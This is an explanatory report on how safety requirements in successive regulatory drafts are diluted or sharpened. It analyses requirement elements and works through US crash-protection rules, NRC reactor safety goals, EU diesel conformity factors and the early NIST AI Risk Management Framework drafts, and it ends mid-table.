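# How technical safety requirements weaken or sharpen across successive regulatory drafts

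## What makes a safety requirement technical, and how a new draft can change it

Rules for risky technologies usually go through several public drafts before anyone has to follow them. Legislators amend a bill, an agency revises a proposed regulation after reading comments, or a committee of engineers votes on successive versions of a standard. Regulators developed rules for car crash protection, reactor safety goals and diesel exhaust limits this way from the 1960s onwards. The main rules for artificial intelligence have followed the same process since 2021: the European Union's AI Act and its supporting documents, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and state laws in California and New York. People who follow these drafts often complain that revisions have weakened the safety provisions. To judge such a complaint, one has to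 know what a provision consists of and which part of it changed.

A requirement is a sentence in a rule, standard or code that tells someone to do or not do something. A safety requirement is technical when checking whether someone met it involves measuring or testing the technology itself, for example by measuring the load on a crash dummy's chest, the soot in a diesel engine's exhaust, or the share of hazardous tasks that an AI model completes. Some technical requirements are duties to evaluate. For AI, this means running a model evaluation, which judges a model's risk by testing what it can do or tends to do. Others set a risk threshold, a stated level of capability, risk or harm at which a duty begins or an activity must stop. A new draft dilutes a requirement when it demands less or makes compliance harder to check, and sharpens it when it demands more or makes compliance easier to check.

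### Who writes the text, and who revises it

*Comparing and Analyzing Policy Formulation of Proposed and Final Public Policies*, by Chen, Weible and colleagues, describes the usual path from bill to statute in US states: a representative or senator sponsors the bill, the first chamber debates and often revises it, and the second chamber then does the same. In the EU, the Commission writes the proposal, the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) each decide on their own amendments, and negotiators for the three institutions agree on a joint text. Legislators can rewrite almost any clause at almost any stage, and they don't have to give a written reason for each change.

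Agencies have less freedom. An American agency gets its power to regulate from a statute, and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the steps it must then follow. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and legal authority, and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180 or more. (No statute fixes the length; a presidential order recommends at least 60 days, according to *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.) The agency must base its final rule on the whole record of data, expert opinion and argument, not on the number of comments for or against it. The rule's preamble must answer the major criticisms and explain why the agency rejected the alternatives. The agency is also limited in how much it can change the text between drafts. It can put minor changes,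 and changes that are a "logical outgrowth" of its proposal, straight into the final rule, but for major changes it may publish a supplemental proposal.

Voluntary frameworks have neither constraint. NIST's staff wrote the AI Risk Management Framework at the direction of Congress, published drafts, held workshops and took comments, but no company has to follow it.

Committees write technical standards. At the international bodies ISO and IEC, national standards organisations send the experts and cast the votes. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a simple majority of the participating members voting is enough unless a specific rule sets another threshold. Each standard has a stability date, before which the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it, according to the Japanese standards bodies' material on the ISO/IEC procedure (JISC/JSA, 2026). A standard binds only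 those who choose to follow it or must do so under a law or contract.

A code of practice falls between law and voluntary guidance. The AI Act calls for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the Code, the Commission's AI Office organised the process, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each draft. Developers do not have to sign the Code, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

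### The parts of a requirement

Political scientists have a standard way of breaking rules into parts, called the Institutional Grammar, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed in 1995. *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) describes software for applying a later version of it. In one of the worked examples, an officer who learns of a violation must fine and report the violator. The grammar splits this rule into the actor (the officer), the verb of obligation ("must"), the action (fine and report), its objects (the violator and the authority that receives the report) and the condition that activates the duty (learning of a violation). The grammar also has slots for constraints on how the actor carries out the action and for an "or else", the sanction for disobeying, but both are empty in this example.

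For comparing drafts of safety rules a slightly different cut is more convenient. Six elements can each change while the others stay fixed, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, uses the same six to code revisions of AI companies' safety policies:

- scope: which products, uses or dangers the requirement covers
- trigger or threshold: the event, date or quantity that starts the duty, or the level at which a risk counts as too high
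- actor: who has to do it, including any outside party
- obligation strength: how binding the verb is
- disclosure: what the actor must reveal, and to whom
- consequence: what has to follow from a given result

In this list, "consequence" covers more than the grammar's "or else". It includes both the step that a bad test result triggers, such as a halt to sales, and the fine for ignoring that step. Disclosure has no slot of its own in the grammar because a duty to publish is normally a separate sentence with its own actor and verb. This makes the duty easy to delete without changing the text around it.

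Obligation strength looks like the simplest of the six, and drafting bodies have conventions for it. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on standards and workplace safety, warned committees to choose these verbs carefully, because a badly chosen one leaves users room for interpretation that nobody intended. Conventions also differ between bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force treats "must" and "shall" as equivalent, while ISO and IEC keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the standard, such as a law. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, publishes a guide to using both sets of conventions. In company policies, a plain present-tense statement ("we test every model") also works as a promise. Zhu ranks this form highest, along with "must"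 and "will", followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend".

A drafter can also weaken a duty without changing the verb, by leaving "shall" in place and adding a few words after it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) lists ways negotiators have softened treaties that are binding on their face. The 1994 climate convention requires states to act, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements have an escape clause for "extraordinary events", and each state judges for itself whether such events have occurred. The articles of the International Monetary Fund oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies.

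A threshold also needs a test method, which in Frantz's scheme would go in the slot for constraints on how the actor carries out the action. Suppose a rule bars any AI model that scores above 20% on a set of dangerous tasks, and a model has a 15% chance of completing any one of them on a single attempt. If the method allows one attempt per task, the model should score about 15% and pass. If it allows five independent attempts and counts a task as done when any of them succeeds, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, and it fails. The number of tasks matters as well, because scores vary by chance. On a test of 200 tasks, a model whose true success rate is exactly 20% will score between about 14% and 26% in 95% of runs. The score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. A tester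 who does little of it can report a low score for an unsafe model. Drafters can therefore loosen a limit by editing an annex on test procedure, and a reader who checks only the threshold will miss the change.

### How much it demands, and how easily an outsider can check it

The word "dilution" conflates how much a requirement demands with whether it is checkable. A requirement is checkable if two competent outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether someone met it.

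Abbott and colleagues draw nearly this distinction for international law. They treat obligation (whether a rule binds), precision (whether it is unambiguous) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret and apply it) as varying independently, and they separate all three from how strict the rule is. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise but explicitly not binding, while the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly too general to apply. In a footnote, they give an example credited to Fred Schauer, in which drivers normally go at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. A sign reading "drive slowly" makes them slow to 40, while a speed limit of 55 lets them speed up. The limit is still more precise, because two observers with a radar gun will always agree on whether a driver has exceeded it but may disagree on whether the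 driver is going "slowly".

So a vague phrase doesn't always weaken a requirement, because it can cover harms that nobody foresaw. The European Economic Community's competition rules banned price-fixing by name, then added a general ban on agreements that distort competition to cover cases the drafters could not list in advance. That worked because a court had the authority to interpret the general ban, and its rulings, together with later regulations, built up a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues point out that where no such authority exists, the people who interpret an imprecise norm are mostly the ones it was supposed to restrain. How much a phrase like "appropriate measures" weakens a requirement therefore depends a good deal on who decides what is appropriate.

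### An invented requirement, rewritten six times

The following requirement and its revisions are invented. The first draft reads: "An independent laboratory shall test each model before release; a model scoring above 20% shall not be released." An annex specifies the test method and stays the same throughout. Each row of the table changes one element of the first draft.

| Element changed | Wording in the new draft | Demand | Ease of checking |
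|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An independent laboratory shall test each *substantially new* model before release; a model scoring above 20% shall not be released. | Lower | Lower |
| Threshold | An independent laboratory shall test each model before release; a model scoring above 20%, *or otherwise posing an unacceptable risk*, shall not be released. | Higher | Lower |
| Actor | *The developer* shall test each model before release; a model scoring above 20% shall not be released. | Lower | Lower |
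| Obligation strength | An independent laboratory *should* test each model before release; a model scoring above 20% shall not be released. | Lower | Lower |
| Disclosure | An independent laboratory shall test each model before release *and publish the score and the test conditions*; a model scoring above 20% shall not be released. | Higher | Higher |
| Consequence | An independent laboratory shall test each model before release; a model scoring above 20% shall not be released *until the developer has filed a plan to reduce the risk*. | Lower | About the same |

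The change in the threshold row makes the requirement stricter on paper but harder to check. A regulator could now block a model that scored 5% but was dangerous in some way the test does not cover. However, two outsiders with the same test report could disagree about what counts as "unacceptable". If a third draft removed the added words, the requirement would demand less and be easier to check, so campaigners could correctly say it had been weakened and engineers could correctly say it had been sharpened.

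"Should" makes the test only a recommendation, which also weakens the ban in the second half of the sentence. The ban still uses "shall", but it applies only to a model with a score, so a developer can avoid it by skipping the test. An outsider who finds that no test took place cannot call it a breach.

When the developer replaces the laboratory, the requirement stays as clear as before, and two outsiders reading the developer's report would still agree on whether the score is above 20. They would have less reason to trust the score, though, because the developer now controls the elicitation and gains from a low result. The change in the disclosure row increases trust by making the score easier to check. Under the first draft, only the laboratory and its client need to see the result. Publishing it adds a small burden but lets anyone compare the score with the limit, and another laboratory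 could use the published test conditions to try to repeat the work. Publishing the tasks themselves would be unwise, since developers could then train later models on them.

"Substantially new" exempts updates to existing models from testing unless they are substantial, but it doesn't specify which updates are. A drafter could keep the exemption and remove this ambiguity by defining the term, for example by the amount of additional training. The plan in the consequence row is as easy to verify as the ban was, because the developer either filed one or did not. But the developer has to do far less, because the new draft replaces a required outcome with a required process and sets no standard for the plan's quality.

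### The limits of comparing drafts

Revisions change several elements at once, often in a single sentence, so anyone who counts them needs a convention for mixed cases. When a commitment is weakened in some respects and strengthened in others, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it. This is defensible, but a different convention would give a different total. Counting every edit would be worse, since most rewording doesn't change the duty.

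Length is also a poor guide to how much a draft demands. Added exemptions can make a bill longer, and a shorter draft can demand as much as the longer one it replaced. Chen and colleagues used software that identified grammatical components to compare the introduced and passed versions of 105 bills on oil and gas development in six US states between 2007 and 2017. On average across the states, the text expanded more than it shrank, though not in every state. They caution that such counts are reliable across many bills but may not capture what changed in any one of them.

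Drafters often move clauses into annexes, companion documents or guidance, so confirming that a missing clause was deleted requires searching those texts. The new location also matters, because a duty moved into a list of recommendations is no longer binding, even if its wording is unchanged.

The first public draft is also an imperfect baseline. Drafters who expect to bargain may ask for more than they hope to get, and measuring the final text against such an opening bid will overstate the loss. It is just as possible to understate the loss, because the first public draft is seldom the first draft. The White House reviews significant agency rules before the agency publishes the proposal, generally within 90 days according to EELP, and again before the final rule. SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Federal Rulemaking Process and Small Business Consideration* (2024), a guide from the US Small Business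 Administration, describes an even earlier stage. When the Environmental Protection Agency, the workplace safety agency OSHA or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau plans a rule with a major impact on small businesses, it has to convene a small business review panel before it develops the proposal. A comparison of published versions will not show any softening that happens at those stages.

Comparing two versions also doesn't show who caused the difference. Chen and colleagues call the negotiation between them a "black box" and say that their method does not look inside it. A company may have asked for a deletion that the drafters had already decided on, or two groups may have asked for the same deletion for unrelated reasons. An agency rule at least has a preamble with the official explanation, which reduces the guesswork a little. When legislators amend a bill in committee, they may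 give no reason.

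## 1966 to 2022: car crash protection, reactor safety goals and diesel limits

The reasons for the changes are clearer for three older rules, because judges and agency staff later reconstructed the drafting in detail. The rules cover protection for people in car crashes, the risk of reactor accidents, and nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. In each case, the best-known number hardly changed between drafts, but the drafters changed the requirements for meeting it.

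### A crash test that a detachable belt could pass

In 1966 the US Congress told the Department of Transportation to write safety standards for new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Standard 208, issued in February 1967, required seat belts, but only about 20 to 30% of occupants wore lap belts and 1 to 5% wore the lap-and-shoulder combination, according to the evidence in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (6th Cir. 1972), a federal appeals court ruling on a later version of the standard. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted passive, or automatic, restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. In a July 1969 notice, the department proposed airbags in new cars by January 1972.

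The next proposal moved the deadline to January 1973. The final rule of November 1970 moved it to July 1973 for front seats, a revision of March 1971 moved it to August 1973, and an amendment of February 1972 moved it to August 1975. In the last two years before that date, carmakers could instead fit belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. When the manufacturers complained in court about the repeated revisions, the judges replied that nearly all the revisions were made in response to the manufacturers' own comments and petitions, and that they had generally relaxed the requirements or allowed more time.

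The requirement took the form of a crash test in which a car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, while instruments inside the dummies in its seats recorded the forces on them. Full protection also meant passing angled, side and rollover tests. The 1972 version set limits for three parts of the body. The chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity), except in very brief peaks. At a constant 60 g, a body moving at 30 miles per hour stops in about 15 centimetres, so a restraint has to spread the stop over at least that distance. The load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. For the head, the limit was a score of 1,000 on an index that combines deceleration with duration. The score is the average deceleration in g over an interval, raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the length of the interval in seconds, using the interval that gives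 the highest result. An average of 60 g reaches 1,000 in 36 milliseconds, and an average of 80 g reaches it in less than 18.

In 1972 the Sixth Circuit upheld most of the rule. It held that the department could require technology that carmakers had not yet perfected and could prefer automatic restraints to ordinary belts. But the court struck down the specification for the test dummy. NHTSA had borrowed it from an engineering society, whose own committee regarded it as a guide for research, not a rigid set of specifications. It allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible and left similar latitude in the chest and head, so two conforming dummies could give different readings in the same crash. The judges held that an objective test must produce identical results under identical conditions and must rest on instrument readings, not opinion. That is close to what "checkable"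 means in this report, though somewhat stricter.

NHTSA had anticipated that the dummies could make its test results differ from a manufacturer's. If a car passed the manufacturer's test but failed the agency's, NHTSA promised not to treat the failure as a violation as long as the dummies caused the difference. The court called this promise illusory because NHTSA would still have to judge the cause in each case.

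Judge William Miller dissented. He thought the injury limits were objective because anyone could measure them, and he warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that could save many lives. His concern about delay had merit. NHTSA created a new set of dummy specifications in 1973, according to Rhule's paper on crash dummies, but the department did not reimpose an automatic restraint requirement until 1977.

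Meanwhile, a much less noticed change by NHTSA did more damage. Most of the details are in the footnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1971 NHTSA had agreed to accept automatic belts, which hang from the door and close around the occupant when the door shuts, as an alternative to airbags. Its proposal that year required any emergency release to leave the belt in one piece. In April 1974, at a carmaker's suggestion, it allowed an ordinary buckle instead, on condition that an interlock and a warning buzzer pressed people to refasten it. Drivers hated interlocks, and later that year Congress banned requirements for them and for continuous buzzers. NHTSA then removed both safeguards from the rule but kept the buckle, so an owner could undo an automatic belt once and never wear it again.

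The crash test could not detect whether people would unbuckle their belts, because the dummies stayed buckled. It measured how well a restraint protects a body that is wearing it, but regulators required automatic restraints because so few people were wearing their belts. Congress had asked for performance standards so that carmakers could compete over designs, and any device that kept the readings under the limits complied, including a detachable belt, which cost less than an airbag.

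The requirement then changed with each Secretary of Transportation. William Coleman suspended it in 1976. He found automatic restraints technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. Brock Adams dropped the demonstration within months of taking office and issued a new mandate in 1977, which would cover large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984. NHTSA estimated that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, which NHTSA had allowed in the rule in 1974. Andrew Lewis reopened the rulemaking in February 1981, citing the industry's economic difficulties,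 and NHTSA rescinded the requirement in October. It argued that owners would detach the belts, so it could not reliably predict an increase in belt use of even five percentage points, and the industry would spend about $1 billion for very little benefit.

Insurance companies sued, and in June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the rescission was arbitrary in at least one respect. NHTSA still considered airbags effective, but its explanation did not discuss an airbags-only rule. If detachable belts were useless, that was a reason only to stop accepting them. The government's lawyers argued in court that, among other things, airbags were difficult to fit in small cars, but the justices refused to consider reasons that the agency had not given at the time. They also rejected the industry's argument that courts should review the repeal of a rule as leniently as a refusal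 to write one, and held that an agency must justify revoking a safety standard under the same test as adopting one.

The vote on the belts themselves was five to four. Surveys of cars already on the road showed belt use of 84% in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, against 34% in those with manual ones. For Chevettes the figures were 72% and 34%, and they were almost the same (70% and 31%) in 1980, when General Motors dropped the interlock. NHTSA replied that the buyers were atypical and that the cars had devices to discourage detachment. The majority accepted that the agency could discount the surveys, but found that it had ignored inertia, since an occasional belt user who refastens an automatic belt stays protected on every later trip until somebody undoes it. Justice William Rehnquist, for the four dissenters on this point, found NHTSA's explanation adequate and added that a new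 administration may reasonably weigh costs and public resistance differently from the old one.

The Court returned the question to NHTSA but did not put the requirement back into force. The department suspended the requirement for a year while it considered alternatives and read nearly 8,000 comments. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) then required carmakers to fit automatic restraints in 10% of cars built from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988 and all cars from September 1989. During the first three years, a car that protected its driver by some means other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to try airbags.

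The rule also had an escape clause under which the whole requirement would lapse if, before April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the US population passed seat-belt laws that met certain conditions. (An alternative that the department published in May 1984 would have required three-quarters of the states.) The clause was a concession to industry, but the department also believed that well-enforced belt laws would save the most lives soonest at almost no cost. Because the carmakers' duty now depended on votes in state legislatures, they had a strong reason to lobby for belt laws. The Secretary never determined that the states had met the condition, and the requirement took full effect in September 1989.

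Even then, manufacturers could choose the weaker device. NHTSA listed automatic belts and airbags as the two types on offer in new cars in a letter about the escape clause. Congress ended the choice with the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, which required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. The act also required owners' manuals to warn that an airbag supplements a belt and does not replace it, a provision now in the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*.

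The requirement kept its 30 mph barrier test and the idea of injury limits, but its deadline slipped from 1972 to 1989 for any automatic device and to 1997 for airbags. Two outside interventions, the insurers' lawsuit and the statute, brought the requirement back. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,828 people by February 1997, and expected them to save more than 3,000 a year once every car and light truck had them. Airbags also killed some people, mostly children and small women sitting close to the bag. The test had not revealed this danger because it used a dummy the size of an average man. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) required airbags that put those groups at less risk, and added smaller dummies to the tests.

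### The reactor safety goals

Engineers can't crash-test a full-size reactor, so they calculate its risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, then estimate how often each would occur, how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm. Each step adds uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no official figure for acceptable risk in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The law required it to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress had not defined the phrase. Two inquiries into the accident told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces the resulting drafts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

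The NRC's standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, made the first proposal in October 1980. For each kind of risk, it proposed an upper limit, beyond which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower level to aim for. To set the numbers for delayed cancer deaths, it looked at coal, whose pollution it assumed killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Nuclear power would have an upper limit of 10 deaths for the same output and a goal of fewer than two. Even a plant that met all the limits would have to reduce its risk further, until it was "as low as reasonably achievable". The committee tentatively defined this as spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early one.

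The Commission issued its own draft in February 1982, released a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial, and adopted a final policy statement in August 1986. All three stated two goals in words: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. The numbers in the three versions compare as follows.

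| Quantity | Draft, 1982 | Trial version, 1983 | Final statement, 1986 | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from an accident | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, within 1 mile | Same ratio, for an "average individual" | Same ratio, as a health objective | About 5 in 10 million per year; staff usually rely on a substitute measure |
| Death from cancer | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, within 50 miles | Same | Same ratio, within 10 miles | About 2 in a million per year |
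| Core melt | Normally below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | No number | Staff benchmark from 1990 |
| Large release of radioactive material | No number | No number | Below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, for staff to examine | No agreed definition; a substitute of 1 in 100,000 from 1997 |
| Value of avoiding radiation exposure | $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of collective dose) | Same, mainly for plants that miss an objective | No number | Cost-benefit analysis continues under separate guidelines |

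The meaning of the 0.1% ratio changed across the drafts, although the ratio looks like the most stable item in the table. The advisory committee had wanted to limit the risk to the most exposed person near a plant. The 1982 draft referred to "an individual" or the nearby population, and the 1983 version to an average individual, which permits a higher risk for the most exposed person. The final statement tightened the cancer objective by averaging the risk over everyone within 10 miles of the plant instead of 50. Exposure would be concentrated near the plant, so the 50-mile average includes many people who would receive almost none. The 10-mile average is higher for the same plant, so the plant has to be safer to stay under 0.1%. For remote sites where no one lives within a mile of the boundary, the Commission also required analysts to assume that someone does.

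In 1983 the Commission removed the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the second goal and said that there should be no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the numerical objectives. The 1982 draft had expected improvement to continue beyond those objectives, but now it could stop once they were met. The figures stayed the same, so a table of thresholds would not show the change.

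The final statement dropped the core melt figure, although the advisory committee had urged more attention to it. Instead, the Commission promised to pursue regulation that would give "reasonable assurance" against any severe core damage accident at an American plant. Taken literally, this is stricter than the old figure. If 100 reactors, roughly the American total, each had a core melt frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in 20 years would be about 18%. But the new wording is much harder to check, because no one can say what risk assessment result would count as reasonable assurance.

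None of these numbers was binding on plant operators. During the trial the Commission barred their use in licensing and in its hearings, and the 1986 statement allowed them only as one factor in a licensing decision. In 1990 the Commission explained that risk assessments were still too uncertain for such numbers to serve as licensing requirements. This was a serious argument, because assessors could differ widely on the same plant, and a limit that two competent teams can apply with opposite results has the same defect as the crash dummy in the Sixth Circuit case. But it left the goals as a standard only for the NRC's regulations as a whole.

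The staff revived the core damage figure. In the same 1990 decision, the Commission called 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on accident prevention, but insisted that it was not a requirement. The figure went on to influence decisions on "backfits", the upgrades that the NRC can order at existing plants. Unless an upgrade is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Under guidelines issued in 1995, a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year counted as clearly substantial, with more room for judgement about smaller reductions. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, told the commissioners that the policy statement was not a regulation and that its main influence had been on these guidelines.

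By contrast, the Commission let its staff abandon work on the large release figure in June 1993. It had published a frequency for large releases without defining them. Staff first suggested a release that could cause an early death outside the plant, then spent several years trying to express this as a quantity of radioactive material. In 1993 they reported that any definition, combined with a frequency of 1 in a million reactor-years, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The objective for prompt death works out at about 5 in 10 million per year. At the large release frequency, the average neighbour would reach that level only if each release carried a 50% chance of killing them. The true chance would be far smaller, because wind would blow most of the material elsewhere and most people would evacuate.

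A narrower event replaced it, the large early release, which escapes before people nearby can evacuate effectively. Draft guidance from 1997 set the frequency at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Staff had derived this figure from existing risk assessments as the level needed to meet the prompt death objective without undue conservatism. It served alongside the core damage figure as a criterion for judging operators' requests to change their plants. Under the guidance, a plant above either figure should propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same.

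These substitutes prevailed because people could calculate them. By the mid-1990s most operators had completed risk assessments, and core damage frequency is the first result they produce. Estimating deaths requires further models of the release, the weather and the evacuation. No court or statute forced the NRC to bring the number back, and the NRC never wrote the practice into the policy itself. Travers (2000) presented possible amendments to the commissioners in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, and staff later drafted a text that included both working figures and deleted the unused one. The Commission declined to issue it in 2001, and the 1986 statement was still unamended in August 2025.

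The Commission was also unwilling to make its rules stricter when reactor designs improved. When manufacturers began designing reactors for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000, it praised them but said it would not base new requirements on the industry's own targets. A 2019 industry method for newer reactor types does say that the average risks "shall not exceed" the two health figures in the table. The NRC endorsed that method, with clarifications, in 2020, but applicants may use another.

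The NRC's reactor safety goals have never included a number for land contamination. They are based on deaths, but as NRC staff pointed out in 1997, citing Chernobyl, a reactor accident can make a large area uninhabitable without killing many people. In 2000 the staff recommended against a numerical goal for land contamination because the models were too weak, and suggested a sentence about avoiding harm to the environment instead. The Commission did not adopt that sentence. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it considered a new policy on property damage but chose to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

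### Eighty milligrams, multiplied

In 2007 the European Parliament and the Council limited nitrogen oxide emissions from the "Euro 6" generation of diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed driving cycle that manufacturers knew in advance. On the road, many diesel cars emitted several times the limit. In September 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

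The European Commission was already preparing an additional test, in which a car drives in ordinary traffic with a portable analyser attached to its exhaust pipe. It had to decide how closely the road result must match the limit, and it did so with a multiplier called the conformity factor. A car passes if its emissions on the road are no higher than the legal limit times the factor. The Commission reportedly opened with a factor of 1.6, falling later to 1.2, or 128 and then 96 milligrams. On 28 October 2015 a committee of experts from the national governments voted for 2.1 and then 1.5:

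80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

80 mg/km × 1.5 = 120 mg/km

The higher factor applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. The lower factor applied to new models from January 2020 and to all new cars from January 2021. A motion in the European Parliament to block the measure failed narrowly in February 2016, and the Commission adopted it that April as Regulation 2016/646. The limit of 80 stayed in the 2007 law. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* attributed the concession to industry lobbying.

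Whether this diluted the limit depends on the baseline. A car could now emit more than twice as much on the road as the 2007 text allowed and still pass. But even 168 milligrams was much less than cars were actually emitting, and the road test was much harder to cheat than the laboratory one. Defenders of the compromise could fairly say that Europe had no enforceable road limit before. That is a reason to have a road test, but it doesn't explain why the factor had to be 2.1.

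The Commission defended the multiplier on technical grounds by citing measurement error. A portable analyser is exposed to vibration and temperature changes and is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so a car that truly emits 80 milligrams may register more. Some tolerance is reasonable, but under the regulation, only part of the multiplier covered error. The lasting factor of 1.5 consisted of the limit plus a margin of 0.5 for uncertainty, while the extra 0.6 in the temporary factor, worth 48 milligrams, gave manufacturers time to adapt. The margin also worked entirely in the manufacturers' favour. Analysers can read low as well as high, and with a pass mark of 120 milligrams, a car that truly emits 150 passes if the instrument reads 20% low.

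Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were struggling with polluted air, challenged the regulation, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the part that set the factors. The court held that the limit was an essential element of a law made by the Parliament and the Council, so the Commission could not alter it through a technical measure, as it had done by multiplying the limit for the test. In response to the argument from error, the court said that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this wide made it impossible to know whether a car had met the Euro 6 limit during the test. It left the factors in force for a grace period so that the EU could replace them.

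Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended in June 2021 that it reject the appeals, and Agence Europe's *Dieselgate* reported his view that the Commission had changed the limits illegally. In January 2022 the court nevertheless set the annulment aside in *Germany – Ville de Paris and Others v Commission* (2022), because the cities had no right to sue. Under EU law a city can challenge a regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly concerns it. The cities had argued that this one did, because EU rules would prevent them from keeping approved cars off their streets. The court held that the directive in question governs the sale and registration of vehicles, not their later use, and that a city does not breach it by creating a low-emission zone, as the Climate Litigation Database's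 *Ville de Paris and Others v. European Commission* explains. The court therefore never ruled on whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

The American insurers in the seat-belt case had faced no such obstacle, and their lawsuit made NHTSA defend its reasons. In Europe, the only court to examine the multiplier had found it unlawful, but it stayed in place. The road limit moved closer to 80 milligrams because the regulation required the Commission to review the error margin as instruments improved. The Commission cut the margin to 0.43 in 2018, which allowed 114 milligrams, and a later revision lowered it to 0.10 for new models, which allowed 88.

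## 2021 to 2026: the drafts of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The NRC's safety goals did not bind plant operators, but they contained numbers. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also non-binding, and it has never contained a risk threshold. Congress called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022, then released version 1.0 in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST also published the comments it received, so the drafting is easier to follow than most. Between the concept paper and version 1.0, the guidance on testing became much more detailed, but each organisation still decided how much risk was acceptable.

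### Four functions

The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (NIST, 2021) proposed the four functions that still organise the framework. Under "map", a bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, for instance, would work out what the model is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it would test for those problems, such as by comparing error rates between groups of applicants. Under "manage", it would decide which risks to reduce and whether to use the model at all. "Govern" covers the policies, training and lines of responsibility behind the other three.

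NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, short descriptions of outcomes. One subcategory in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reads, "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The sentence has no actor and no verb of obligation. It describes what other people might do, so it isn't a promise by NIST either. NIST also told readers of the second draft that they could choose which categories to use.

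The concept paper also included Implementation Tiers, which NIST took from its earlier cybersecurity framework. The tiers would have helped an organisation judge, and tell others, whether its processes and staff were good enough for the risks it faced. NIST left them out of the March 2022 draft and offered to put them back if people found them useful, but never restored them. The tiers could have given outsiders a common scale for comparing organisations' risk management, though they would not have limited risk.

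### From the concept paper to version 1.0

The table compares four topics across the concept paper, the March draft (NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, 2022), the August draft of the same title, and version 1.0.

| Matter | December 2021 | March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | No separate section | NIST does not prescribe "risk thresholds"; owners, industries, communities or regulators can set them | NIST does not prescribe "risk tolerance"; the same groups can influence it | Same, but organisations without guidelines to follow "should define reasonable risk tolerance" |
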